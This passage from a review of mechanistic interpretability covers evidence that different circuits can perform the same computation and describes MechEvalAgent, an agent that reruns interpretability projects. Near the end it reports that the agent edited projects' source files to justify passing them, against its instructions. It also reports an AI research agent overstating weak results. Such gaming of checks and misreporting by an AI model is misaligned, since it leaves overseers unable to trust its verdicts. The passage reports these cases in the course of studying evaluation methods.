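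Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same methods detected the difference.

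In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, varying choices that a competent analyst could defend, such as how to switch off parts of the model and how to measure the effect. He turned each of the 7,561 usable results into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers. When Mahale removed circuit size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits were also not interchangeable in function, whereas those of Makou and colleagues, who used one discovery method throughout, were. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

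A single task may also involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits extracted from variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. A circuit extracted for the whole task may therefore combine several mechanisms.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested an increasingly common kind of demonstration. In one example, the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz asked three smaller models who killed the main character's father, and replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question about who the main character is. This usually changed the answer to Simba, and the same method usually changed the answers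 to similar two-step questions. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the choice of intervention matters. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The model's preference for the right answer depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

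### Running the research again

The evidence for a circuit is an experiment on a network, and its provenance is the code and data behind the result. Readers can only check a sentence in INDRA by reading the paper it came from, but they can check a circuit by rerunning the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent built to do this.

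They gave it 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an AI research agent had tried to replicate a published study, and in another ten it had investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. MechEvalAgent worked through a list of pass-or-fail checks:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the results and the code follows the plan.
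- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and does what it should, and whether a fresh session that has not seen the report gets results within 5% of the original.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for a new model or new examples.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. On average, projects failed 60% of the checks on running the code and 27.3% of the checks on consistency. None of the 20 projects by the AI research agent reported adequate measures of statistical uncertainty, while six of the ten human repositories did.

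These rates don't mean that 90% of the findings were false, because MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times and counted a failure in any run, and some checks concerned tidiness, such as whether the code repeated itself. But several failures were serious. One report used the phrase "strongly supports" to describe its results for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong answer. Another gave a correlation of 0.66, while the rerun gave 0.72, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples and this was not disclosed. One human repository lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments.

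To test MechEvalAgent, three of the researchers assessed the projects themselves with the same checklist, one person per project. They agreed with the agent on more than 80% of the checks. This is good but less impressive than it sounds, because most checks passed, and two judges marking at random at similar rates would agree on roughly two-thirds. Versions of the agent that could not run the code agreed with the human judges only about 45% of the time.

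MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the human judges found and reported 51 more. Some of these came from different readings of the checklist, especially about repeated code, but others were real errors that the judges had missed. In one project, a human judge criticised the research agent for switching to another model without justification, but the code showed that it had switched only after the first model failed to load. In another, a human judge noticed that a reported average came from a single task, which MechEvalAgent had missed. The human judges spent 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent took under half an hour for the AI-generated projects and about an hour for the others.

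Rerunning code can show that a circuit does what its discoverers reported, but not that it is the only circuit that does. Each of the 85 XOR circuits would pass again. The generalisability checks don't solve this either, because one successful example was enough to pass.

The checker also created a provenance problem. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes.
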